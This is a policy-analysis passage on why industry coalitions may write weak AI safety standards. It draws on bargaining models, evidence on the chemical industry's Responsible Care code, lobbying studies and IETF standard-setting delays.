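Their argument assumes that members decide by vote and have no veto. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrated it with eleven states, ordered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that will tolerate the most. They vote on a single limit for everybody. If all eleven belong, the sixth state is the median and its preferred limit wins. If only the first five belong, the third state is the median and the limit is much tighter. These founders can admit the other states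 as those states come to accept a tight limit.

If the seven firms started narrow, the three exposed ones would adopt a standard of 8 and wait for others to join. A newcomer would gain from that standard only if its exposure were at least 4, so none of the other four would join now. The firm with an exposure of 3 would lose 8 by complying, but it might still apply if customers began to insist on membership or if a serious accident made it care more about safety. In theory, a small coalition can become large, as in one result from *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, which models how membership of such agreements changes over time.

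Hovi and Sprinz pointed out that a veto can also protect a strict rule once it exists, however ambitious it is, if the old rule stays in force when members fail to agree. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could keep them in place. Similarly, if three firms have adopted a standard of 8 and amendments need everyone's consent, a fourth firm that joins later can't weaken it on its own.

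When new rules need every member's consent, a member that joins later can block them. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on consensus in the world trade system, raises the possibility that an organisation becomes less effective as it admits members, even if breadth and depth did not conflict when it began. Chacha and Nussipov expected nearly the reverse in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, arguing that large groups of states face a trade-off between breadth and depth in their initial agreements, when their preferences differ most, but not in follow-up ones.

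The risk of being stuck with outdated rules seems considerable for AI. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued in 1988 that policies tend to become outdated as circumstances change if amending them requires unanimous consent, because a single member who prefers the existing policy can keep it in place. A coalition that had set the threshold for its rules at 10^26 training operations would now need every member's agreement to change it, including any member whose powerful models fall just below it.

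### Gilligan's reply

Gilligan argued that the trade-off depends on assuming that every member must do the same thing, which many agreements don't require. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, gave each country its own limit on emissions. If two countries are willing to make deep cuts and a third is not, letting the first two pollute more doesn't make the treaty more attractive to the third. The first two can keep their strict limits and give the third a looser one that is still better than nothing.

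In his formal model, each state wants to keep its own pollution near a preferred level and wants every other state's to be zero. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and every invited state must accept it. In a worked example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four cleaner states lowers the total to 3.47, while a treaty among all five lowers it to 2.18, even though the fifth state still emits 1.34. When the fifth state joins, the three cleaner states that didn't propose the treaty cut their emissions to 0.11 units each instead of 0.33, and in return they benefit from the fifth state's cuts. The proposer emits slightly more under the larger treaty, but not enough to offset the other states' cuts.

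Gilligan acknowledged that the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any. In the model, it joins only because a refusal by any invited state stops the whole treaty and restarts negotiations. Few AI coalitions could credibly threaten to halt a standard whenever one invited member refuses to join.

A text that gave the seven firms different duties would have tiers. All seven accept a standard of 2, and the three most exposed accept 8. If those three account for half the risk, total safety is 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. An agreement among only those three would produce 4, and a single rule for all seven would produce 2. On these assumptions the tiered text always produces more safety than the other two, so a broad membership doesn't justify a weak rule on frontier models.

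I doubt that competitors would accept unequal duties as readily as Gilligan's states do.

The states in his model care only about how much the others pollute, whereas a developer that waits a month before each release may lose customers to one that waits a week. Firms exposed to this competition would then be the obstacle, because they might refuse strict duties unless their rivals took on the same ones.

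Some rules also need a common level to work. Gilligan's examples were the European single currency, which has one money supply, and the common external tariff, which required some countries to raise import duties. A shared test for dangerous capabilities is similar, because results from different tests are hard to compare. The delay after a bad result could more easily vary between firms.

Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argued that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives, because the burden of compliance differs between states, but that tailoring separate agreements requires much more negotiation. Seven firms would need 21 agreements to cover every pair. A text with two or three tiers is a compromise that allows some tailoring with less negotiation.

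In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) called the supposed dilemma too simple and probably misleading because depth has several parts. A coalition might gain members by dropping its penalties while keeping its duties precise. A single number for stringency, like s, can't represent that choice.

### Choosing a friendly standards body

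In practice a company can often choose where to take its proposal, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the firms must deal with one another. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice for a technology sponsor who needs to persuade users to adopt the technology.

In the model, users' benefit from a proposal is the sum of its publicly known strength, its quality, which users can't see, and any concessions the sponsor makes, such as free licences. The sponsor chooses the level of concessions and a standards body, which learns the proposal's quality and decides whether to endorse it. Users know how sympathetic the body is to sponsors, and they adopt the proposal only if they expect to benefit. A less sympathetic body endorses less often, but its endorsement is more persuasive to users.

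As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, the known strength is −3, and the sponsor makes no concessions. A body that cared only about users would endorse the proposal when its quality was at least 3, which happens 35% of the time. The sponsor can do better with a friendlier body that endorses anything above −4, which happens 70% of the time. Endorsed proposals then have an average quality of 3, just enough to satisfy users. If the known strength were −1, the sponsor could choose a body that endorses anything above −8 and would succeed 90% of the time. If the strength stayed at −3 but the sponsor made a concession worth 1, the chance would be 80%.

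Lerner and Tirole concluded that sponsors of attractive proposals choose friendly standards bodies and concede little, while sponsors of less attractive ones need tougher bodies and concede more. By this logic, a developer whose models already sell well has little need for a demanding certifier, but would seek one if customers or officials stopped trusting it. This incentive would produce weak standards even if all the firms in a coalition were identical, so it competes with the explanation that differences among firms weaken standards.

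*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) tested the model on nearly 60 bodies, mostly in computing and telecommunications. As the model predicted, bodies oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and the relationship was stronger in fields with many competing bodies. The concessions concerned patents and licences, not safety, and the sample left out bodies that had already failed. One of the paper's examples shows how members can get a strict rule dropped. In 1993 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute proposed automatic licensing of any essential patent that a participant failed to disclose within 180 days. It dropped the requirement in 1995 under pressure from information technology firms.

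The theory allows the opposite pattern where few standards bodies exist. Users discount the endorsement of a body that favours sponsors, so it may have to demand large concessions from them to be believed. A standards body that frontier developers set up for themselves could face the same problem and might need strict rules to persuade outsiders.

### Which practices should survive

Judging by the seven-firm model, a mixed coalition should set higher standards for practices that cost less. If complying costs a quarter as much, the least exposed firm will accept a standard of 8 instead of 2. Publishing a safety policy or naming a contact for incident reports costs most companies very little, so a coalition could require either in precise terms.

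Practices that every member already follows should survive too, since no member has to change anything to comply. They score zero for cost on the stringency scale, but writing them down is still useful. Once a practice is in a text that members can amend only by consensus, a firm that wants to drop it has to persuade the others or publicly break its commitment.

A firm will also accept a costly practice if the private benefit covers the cost. Suppose the least exposed firm gets a private benefit of 3 for each unit of stringency, on top of its exposure of 1. Its limit rises from 2 to 8. Protecting a model from theft is a likely example, because the same security measures keep out both criminals and competitors. Tests that make a product more reliable may be another.

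A coalition can still include a practice that is expensive and brings its members no private return, by making it optional, putting it in a higher tier, or wording it so loosely that each member decides what it means. A requirement for "appropriate" testing, for example, in effect sets a separate standard for each firm. Fixed delays before release, assessors whom the member doesn't choose, and fines are likely to be rare in mixed coalitions, unless all the members face a threat or the group can outvote those who object.

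The model has one important exception, a rule that binds only frontier developers. The four less exposed firms would have no compliance costs and would benefit from any level of stringency, so they would vote for the strictest rule available. The three developers would still choose 8. A mixed coalition should therefore be able to write a strict rule for frontier training, provided that no member, such as a chip supplier, loses from it indirectly. If such a coalition omits the rule or writes a weak one, the frontier developers are the most likely objectors, and a forum of only those companies would probably be no stricter.

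## Statistical studies of trade association safety and environmental codes

In the seven-firm model, every firm follows the standard it signs. Economists have tested that assumption most closely in the American chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main trade association began requiring its members to adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. US plants have had to report their toxic releases to the government every year since 1987, so researchers can compare firms that adopted the code with firms that didn't. Members cut their pollution no faster than other firms. The code may have reduced members' accidents, and investors certainly became less alarmed by the accidents they had.

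### How Responsible Care worked

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cited polls in which favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies.

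The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. Its code consisted of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering subjects such as pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and dealings with customers. The code required firms to carry out certain functions but set no level of performance. The pollution section, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox pointed out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

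Enforcement was light, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that at first only the consultant who compiled the totals knew how any firm was doing. The association set no deadline until 1996, when it gave members three more years to put all the practices in place and began to show a board committee the names of the laggards. Its stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it never expelled anyone, partly because antitrust law limits how far American competitors may punish one another. Some firms reportedly resigned under pressure.

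The pollution section scores about 3 on the ten-point stringency scale. It gets one point for naming a kind of act, one for requiring some extra work and one for the threat of expulsion. It had no trigger and did not require an outside check. The studies of Responsible Care therefore examine what firms do under a fairly weak text.

### Who joins a code without penalties

A voluntary scheme without sanctions tends to attract poor performers who want to benefit from its reputation, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose that lawsuits and protests cost a clean firm 2 a year and a dirty firm 10. Joining a code halves these costs, because a member can argue in court or in the press that it follows accepted practice, but the paperwork costs 2. The dirty firm gains 3 by joining and the clean firm loses 1, so only the dirty firm joins. If the association inspected its members and made the dirty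 firm spend 6 on cleaning up, that firm would lose 3 by joining and would stay out. Outsiders would then have more reason to trust the members, and joining might become worthwhile for the clean firm.

A second problem is moral hazard. Once membership has quietened a firm's critics, the firm has less reason to spend money on improving its safety and environmental performance.

King and Lenox looked for both problems in data on 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

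Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990, as were firms in dirtier branches of the industry, which is consistent with adverse selection. But large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals, and firms with well-known names were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox measured name recognition by asking business students which companies they recognised. All three kinds of firm have more to lose when the industry's reputation suffers, so the code seems to have attracted firms with a stake in that reputation as well as heavy polluters.

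King and Lenox acknowledged that members' fuller reporting of emissions might explain the pollution result. They also found no sign that dirty firms were joining in large numbers or that clean ones were leaving after 1990.

If the lack of penalties attracts polluters, a code with penalties should attract fewer. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a test of this by Lenox and Jennifer Nash, who compared four trade association programmes using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply.

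Lenox rightly offered expulsion only as a speculative explanation, because with four programmes, almost any other difference between them could account for the pattern. The table, based on Nash's descriptions, shows how much the codes in these industries varied around 2000.

| Code | Who adopts it | Outside verification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical manufacturers) | All members | Optional; about half had used it by July 2000 | Pressure from other members; no expulsions |
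| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | All members | Compulsory, every three years | Expulsion, used at least 12 times |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | All members | Optional; about 36 members had chosen it | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile manufacturers) | Volunteers, about a third of members | None | Pressure from other members |

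Customers are another possible explanation. The textile firms that volunteered tended to supply companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. A clean firm with customers like these has a reason to join a code even if nobody expels the dirty ones.

### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox also examined whether members improved faster than comparable non-members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly. The difference was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. A second test removed all fixed differences between firms, so it relied on the few firms that had joined or left during the period. The estimate still pointed to slower improvement but was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox concluded that the code had not made members improve faster, but they were much less sure that it had slowed their improvement.

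King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. Non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the code might have turned the attention of activists and other outsiders to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the code's benefits, because some of them appear in the comparison group. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but these data can't establish how much of that was due to the code.

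The biggest difficulty is that firms choose whether to join. If firms that find pollution hard to cut are the most eager to join, members will improve slowly even under a code that helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised this objection to the earlier study in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. They also distrusted the figures it used to track changes in plants' output, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the government's form.

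They looked for reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Part of the cost of complying with Responsible Care is now unavoidable, so Dow is more likely to join, and if it does, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. Nothing else has changed in Louisiana, so if the code works, pollution there should fall.

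Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this method to plants owned by firms with several sites. For the full sample, which included firms with only one plant, they used other predictors, such as whether a firm had belonged to the association before the code existed. An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Its 95% confidence interval for the code's effect on air pollution per employee ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and found clearer evidence of an increase. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the code. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress.

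The gap between the two versions suggests that the size of the increase depends heavily on the sample and method. The finding of no reduction is more secure. The method assumes, perhaps wrongly, that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it clean up in Louisiana. But if Dow did transfer the lessons, pollution in Louisiana would fall for reasons unrelated to the code, making the code look better than it was. A more serious weakness is the use of employee numbers to represent output. A plant that produced more with the same staff would appear to have become dirtier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried other measures and still found no evidence of a reduction.

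Researchers still disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes in general are effective. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) wrote that some researchers found them quite effective, while others argued just as firmly that they were useless or even harmful.

### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 for non-members. But after correcting for which firms chose to join, the economists estimated that the code had cut the rate at members' plants from 4.31 to 1.32, a fall of 69%.

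This estimate calls for some caution. It implies that without the code, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as non-members actually had, which seems high. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant. When the two economists instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Even the smaller reduction would be a real improvement, though matching can't account for differences the data don't record.

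Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a code could reduce accidents but not pollution because preventing accidents is profitable. An accident exposes a firm to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can often make a plant safer with closer attention. Workers also want to avoid getting hurt. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in question, so a firm might gain nothing from the expense. Under Responsible Care, chief executives had to sign their firms' reports and face their peers at regional meetings. That pressure may have been enough to make them adopt cheap, profitable measures but not costly ones.

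This fits the bargaining model's prediction about practices that privately benefit each member. For an AI developer, securing a model against theft is like preventing accidents, while delaying a release for outside tests is more like cutting pollution.

### Protecting a shared reputation

Firms share a reputation when outsiders can't tell the careful ones from the careless. Each firm then suffers for the others' mistakes, and improving its own conduct only partly protects it. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of the same risk.

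Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured the damage through share prices. They studied how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. They estimated how each firm's shares would normally have moved with the market in the five days after an accident, and treated any difference between the estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the news. The firm that had the accident lost about 1% of its value on average.

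Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same branch by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After the code began, the loss was negligible.

The improvement came from smaller losses after accidents at firms that had adopted the code. Before 1990, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Once the code was in force, that extra loss disappeared. Members gained no more protection than non-members, so the code was a collective good in Olson's sense, and firms outside it could free-ride. Barnett and King could not fully explain why members kept paying for it.

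Barnett and King thought the code worked mainly through communication. Members held thousands of plant tours and met local officials. The association spent millions on advertising and improved the emergency centre that gave advice after accidents. A city official who has toured a plant may be less frightened by an accident there. But Barnett and King had no direct measure of how much any firm communicated, so this part of their account is an inference.

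Only 4% of Barnett and King's observations came from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% figure is uncertain. The later fall also partly reflects a difference between decades, and anything else that calmed investors in the 1990s could have contributed to it. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal were fading and found no good evidence that they were. A general change in investors' mood also wouldn't easily explain why the improvement was concentrated in accidents at members' plants.

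Taken with the pollution studies, these results suggest that a code can protect an industry's reputation without improving its conduct. Investors stopped punishing other chemical firms for members' accidents while members were cutting their pollution no faster than nonmembers. Barnett and King argued that scholars who called such codes failures might have misunderstood the codes' purpose. A trade association can defend a shared reputation by changing what people believe about its members, which may be cheaper than changing what the members do.

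The conclusion that members improved their reputations without improving their conduct is well supported for pollution but doubtful for accidents. If their plants were becoming safer, as the accident study suggests, investors had good reason to worry less about each new accident.

A weak safety code may satisfy the AI companies that wrote it. If a vague code reassures investors and legislators, the most exposed members of the coalition get much of the protection they wanted and have less reason to press the others for strict rules. This would weaken standards even if all members were equally exposed.

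### What happened when outsiders checked

Responsible Care did not require outside certification until 2002. The pollution and accident studies use data from 2001 or earlier, so their results apply to a code that members could adopt without independent inspection.

Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that after his study with Lenox, and some initial resistance, the association changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a system for disciplining firms that did not comply. He wrote that his more recent research "seems to suggest" that these actions had helped. Members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated.

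This evidence for certification is encouraging but thin. The research appeared in 2005, so there had been little time to observe the effects of a requirement introduced in 2002. The new leadership and the threat of discipline arrived at about the same time as the requirement, so any improvement might be due to them. King was also assessing reforms that his own work had helped bring about.

The chemical distributors acted earlier and went further. Their association began requiring members to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier in 1994, and in 1995 it ended the memberships of three firms that refused. In 1998 it voted for on-site audits by a contractor it chose. Nash reported that nine firms lost their membership for refusing these audits, and that only three of the more than 120 firms audited by April 2000 had problems serious enough to need a second visit. These figures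 would fit with audits driving away firms that have something to hide, though some of the nine may have objected only to the expense.

The audit rule scores about 8 on the stringency scale because an outsider could see whether the audit took place, audits were due every three years, members did not choose their auditors, and refusal meant expulsion. It loses points because the burden was moderate and expulsion was the worst penalty. However, the auditors checked only that a firm had procedures, such as a written method for unloading hazardous chemicals from a truck, and not how its workers did the unloading. Seven large manufacturers, including Dow and Shell, negotiated a further inspection that covered workers' practices at distributors handling especially hazardous chemicals.

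Nash called for research on whether these checks had improved distributors' environmental performance. The case is more useful as evidence of where strict rules come from. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit the distributors that handled their products, and distributors grew tired of a different audit from each supplier. A single compulsory audit saved them trouble and helped them keep their business. The pressure came from the manufacturers, and nothing suggests that it depended on the distributors being especially alike.

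The manufacturers had required their distributors to undergo a kind of inspection that was still optional for the manufacturers themselves. Nash called this "lead industry regulation", in which large firms with much of an industry's reputation at stake set rules for the firms they trade with. The arrangement fits the self-protection explanation. A group of frontier developers might similarly demand outside audits of the businesses that build on their models before accepting such audits of their own training.

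### Differences among members

None of these studies directly tests whether associations with more varied members write weaker codes. Every member of Responsible Care adopted the same text, so comparing members with non-members shows how firms behaved under the code, but not why the association didn't write a stricter one. The comparison of four programmes comes closer, but it examines which firms joined, not how much their differences affected the rules.

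Of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, Nash counted only about seven with codes of environmental practice. She suggested that codes were more likely in industries dominated by a few large firms than in industries of small, heterogeneous ones, because large firms bear more of the damage to a shared reputation and can afford to develop a code. This agrees with Olson's account of privileged groups. Her hypothesis rests on a handful of cases, though, and an industry dominated by a few large firms may still produce a weak code, as the chemical manufacturers did.

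Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that large firms were more willing to join, but that the code's effect on pollution did not differ significantly with the size of the plant or the firm. They estimated that the code significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of members' plants. These results are some evidence against the possibility that a few members with the most at stake cut their pollution to keep the programme credible while the rest do nothing.

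The history of Responsible Care may be better evidence of how membership affects strictness. The association's membership changed little during the early 1990s in the traits that King and Lenox measured, and it was still a group of roughly 190 chemical companies in 2000. Yet over the next few years it went from self-assessment to compulsory outside certification. By then academics had published evidence that the code was failing, and Ford and General Motors had told their direct suppliers to get certified under an international environmental standard. Ford doubted that the association's own verification was good enough. The members may have become more alike in ways that nobody measured, but outside pressure is the simpler explanation for the stricter rule.

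## Studies of trade association lobbying and standards committees

Studies of Responsible Care examine a single code. Lobbying records and the archives of standards committees cover many groups, so researchers can compare how groups with different members behave. Conflict between members slows committees down. It is less certain that conflict also weakens the standards they write, and some of the groups with the narrowest membership require the least of their members.

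### Delay, dilution and silence

Disagreement within a group can affect its text in three ways that people often confuse. It can lead to delay, where the group writes the same rule but later; dilution, where it writes a weaker rule; or silence, where it takes no position or publishes nothing.

Suppose a coalition is discussing a rule that members must give an outside assessor 30 days with each new model. Adopting the rule after three years instead of one is delay. Replacing it with a duty to seek "appropriate outside review" is dilution, and dropping the subject is silence. A group can often avoid one of these outcomes by accepting another, for example by ending a long argument with a vague compromise.

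Delay is the easiest to measure because documents have dates. To detect dilution, a researcher needs the early drafts as well as the final text. Silence is the hardest to measure, since groups seldom list the rules they decided not to discuss. The seven-firm bargaining model predicts dilution, or silence if one member would veto every rule. It doesn't cover delay, because its firms agree instantly.

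### Tests of Olson on business lobbying

Olson thought that firms would act together more readily in industries with few firms or a few dominant ones. Political scientists usually test this by checking whether firms are more politically active in more concentrated industries, measuring concentration as the share of an industry's sales that goes to its largest firms, often the top four.

The political scientists Hansen, Mitchell and Drope, in *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005), found little support in earlier research for a link between market structure and firms' political activity. Of the 13 studies they tabulated, eight found no significant relationship, four had mixed results and one had not tested the question directly. They suspected that poor measurement might be to blame, since most of the studies looked only at campaign contributions and used a single measure of concentration.

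They therefore collected data from the 1999–2000 election cycle on the Fortune 1000 and the largest foreign investors in the United States, 1,167 firms in all. They recorded whether each firm lobbied, gave to candidates through a political action committee, or gave "soft money" to parties. About two thirds did at least one. They then tried eight measures of market structure, including the number of firms in the industry, each firm's share of sales, and top-four concentration under three different definitions of an industry.

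None of the eight measures predicted any of the three activities in the way Olson's theory requires. For campaign committees, three measures were significant in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. The measures agreed poorly with one another (two of the concentration ratios had a correlation of only 0.24), so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the result.

Firms' individual dealings with government were better predictors of lobbying. Firms with more federal court cases, more contact with regulators and more government contracts were more likely to lobby. Hansen and colleagues concluded that much business lobbying seeks private benefits, such as a contract or relief from an order. A firm doesn't have to share these benefits with its competitors, so free riding doesn't discourage it from lobbying for them.

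This leaves open why firms join associations at all. More than 70% of politically active firms belonged to politically active associations, compared with 13% of inactive firms. Hansen and colleagues suggested that members may use an association to learn about their rivals' plans or get help with their own problems. If they are right, some companies may sit on an AI safety committee mainly to find out what the others are doing.

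The evidence fit Olson's theory better when researchers examined associations instead of firms. *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* (Drope and Hansen 2009) used lobbying data on associations from the same two years and found that concentrated industries were more likely to have politically active associations. *Futility and Free-Riding* (Drope and Hansen 2009), a study of corporate taxes, found rampant free riding by smaller firms on the largest, which fits Olson's account of the "exploitation" of the great by the small. But firms that spent more on politics did not pay lower tax rates.

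An industry can have an active trade association and still lobby mostly through individual firms. In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) measured how much of each American industry's spending on trade-policy lobbying came from individual firms and how much from associations. Concentrated industries did a larger share of their lobbying through individual firms than competitive industries did. In roughly half of the industries, individual firms accounted for over 90% of the spending.

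The two economists attributed this to how easily customers can switch between products. The maker of a distinctive machine gains from a tariff on that machine alone. A maker of ordinary steel bars would gain little from a tariff on its own type of bar, because buyers would turn to another domestic producer. It therefore needs a tariff that covers the whole industry. In their statistical model, firms' underlying tendency to lobby alone was 18 to 28 percentage points higher in industries with the most distinctive products.

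Both findings can be true, since an association in a concentrated industry may be active while its largest members spend far more on their own lobbying. Anthropic, for example, drafted its own AI bill. A coalition's text may then be weak because the members with the strongest views took their demands directly to legislators.

Concentration also plays a small role in studies with wider coverage. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, compiled nearly a million records of federal lobbying from 1999 to 2017. Concentrated industries did not spend a significantly larger share of their revenue on lobbying than other industries, and their lobbying was not more dominated by a few firms. Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle compared firms across countries and concluded that simple collective action arguments explain little of firms' political activity.

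These results matter less to the question of weak standards than their number suggests, because concentration is a poor stand-in for heterogeneity. Four firms that dominate an industry may want the same law or opposite ones, and a thousand small firms may agree completely. The studies also measure whether firms and associations take part in politics, not what they ask for. Hansen and colleagues mentioned three studies of official decisions, however, two on trade cases and one on Environmental Protection Agency rules, and concentration had no significant effect in any of them. Even so, the evidence gives no reason to expect a coalition to act forcefully just because it has few members.

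### Climate lobbying and the question of who steers

Climate policy is a better test of how trade associations handle disagreement, because members of the same association have wanted opposite laws. Critics say associations adopt the position of their most reluctant members. Their usual example is the US Chamber of Commerce, which in 2009 opposed both the climate bill before Congress and plans to regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. The power companies Exelon, PG&E and PNM Resources left the Chamber over its stance, as did Apple. Nike stayed but gave up its seat on the board.

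These departures show that the members disagreed and that supporters of climate legislation lost the argument. They are weaker evidence that reluctant members had a veto. If every large member had a veto, Exelon could have blocked opposition to the bill as easily as a coal company could have blocked support for it, and the divided Chamber would have kept quiet. Instead it campaigned openly against the bill, which suggests that a majority or a determined faction was in control.

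The rival explanation is that large members steer the association. Many American associations depend on big companies for money, and large, politically active firms hold more than their share of board seats. Some associations also give more votes to members that contribute more. But Apple and Exelon were large too, so size can't be the whole explanation. How much a member has at stake probably matters as well. A carbon price could close a coal producer but would be a minor expense for a computer maker, so the coal producer has more reason to send people to every meeting.

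When dissenters leave a coalition, the group becomes stricter only if the remaining members want strict rules. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed binding limits on emissions in the 1990s, lost BP in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999. The companies that stayed were presumably more alike in their views, but the coalition didn't become any more willing to accept limits before it closed in 2002.

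Coalitions with varied members have sometimes taken strong positions. The US Climate Action Partnership, which began in 2007, brought together environmental groups and companies as different as BP, DuPont, General Electric and Duke Energy, and called for mandatory national limits on emissions. Its members joined because they already favoured legislation, and many expected some form of regulation whatever they did, so the case is weak evidence of what a random mixture of companies would write. It does show that companies with very different costs can support a demanding rule if the organisers choose companies that are willing to.

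These are case histories, and other cases might support different conclusions. The companies that cared most about climate policy were often those it would cost the most. AI safety is different because frontier developers, who would pay for many of the rules, also have the most to lose from a disaster. If the members with the most at stake steer an AI coalition, its text will reflect what frontier developers want, and a restaurant delivery company's indifference will hardly matter.

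### Commercial conflict on internet committees

The strongest evidence that conflict affects a group's output comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate. The IETF began in 1986 as a mainly academic and government body, but people from private companies made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), Simcoe asked whether this change slowed the IETF down. He found that commercial conflict was linked to slower standard-setting, and the version he published in 2012 reports the same main result.

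Simcoe began with a model of a committee in which every member has its own proposal and all must agree on one. Everyone benefits from a better standard, but the member whose proposal is chosen gains something extra, such as licence fees or a head start. The others can hold out in the hope that their own proposal will win later. The winner can offer them concessions, though they may gain less from a concession than the winner gives up.

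In Simcoe's model, committees wait too long only if members want different proposals to win and concessions are worth less to the firm that receives them than to the firm that makes them. Suppose two firms each expect a payoff of 5 from waiting. Adopting one firm's proposal today is worth 8 to that firm and 3 to the other, 11 in total, so waiting wastes 1. The second firm needs another 2 to agree. If concessions keep their full value, the first firm can give up 2, keep 6 and still do better than by waiting. If the second firm gets only half the value of each concession, the first has to give up 4. That leaves it with 4, so it prefers to wait as well.

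To test this, he used 2,601 drafts that went to 249 committees between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the percentage of organisations on a committee's mailing list whose email addresses ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio".

Commercial committees might also have had harder technical problems, which would have made a simple comparison misleading. Simcoe therefore also used a second type of document, the guidance and experimental ideas that the same committees publish through the same procedure but without endorsing them. A slow chairman or a difficult technology should delay both types, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow.

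Each extra percentage point of commercial participation in committees added about 7.8 days to the time an endorsed standard took, compared with unendorsed documents. Participation rose by 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of almost eight months. Other methods gave estimates between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, and a comparison of documents from the same committee gave 5.4, so the direction of the effect is clear but its exact size is uncertain.

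Some conflicts were easy to identify, such as when Microsoft and AOL both submitted proposals to an instant messaging committee while competing for the same market. Delays were longest for the protocols closest to users' applications, where companies were inventing new products, and short or absent for basic routing, where the main designs were already settled.

Simcoe's measure captures commercial stakes more than variety, which complicates the hypothesis about mixed coalitions. An all-company committee is in one sense less varied than one split evenly between companies and universities, yet delays kept growing as commercial participation rose from 60% to 100%. Rival companies, each with its own technology to sell, were slower than a mixed group with less at stake commercially. A forum of frontier developers could face similar delays.

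There is some evidence that variety matters too. Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than others, again relative to unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggested that these authors had less to trade, since a university can't offer a company a patent licence or a favour in another committee. The gap shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents within the same committee.

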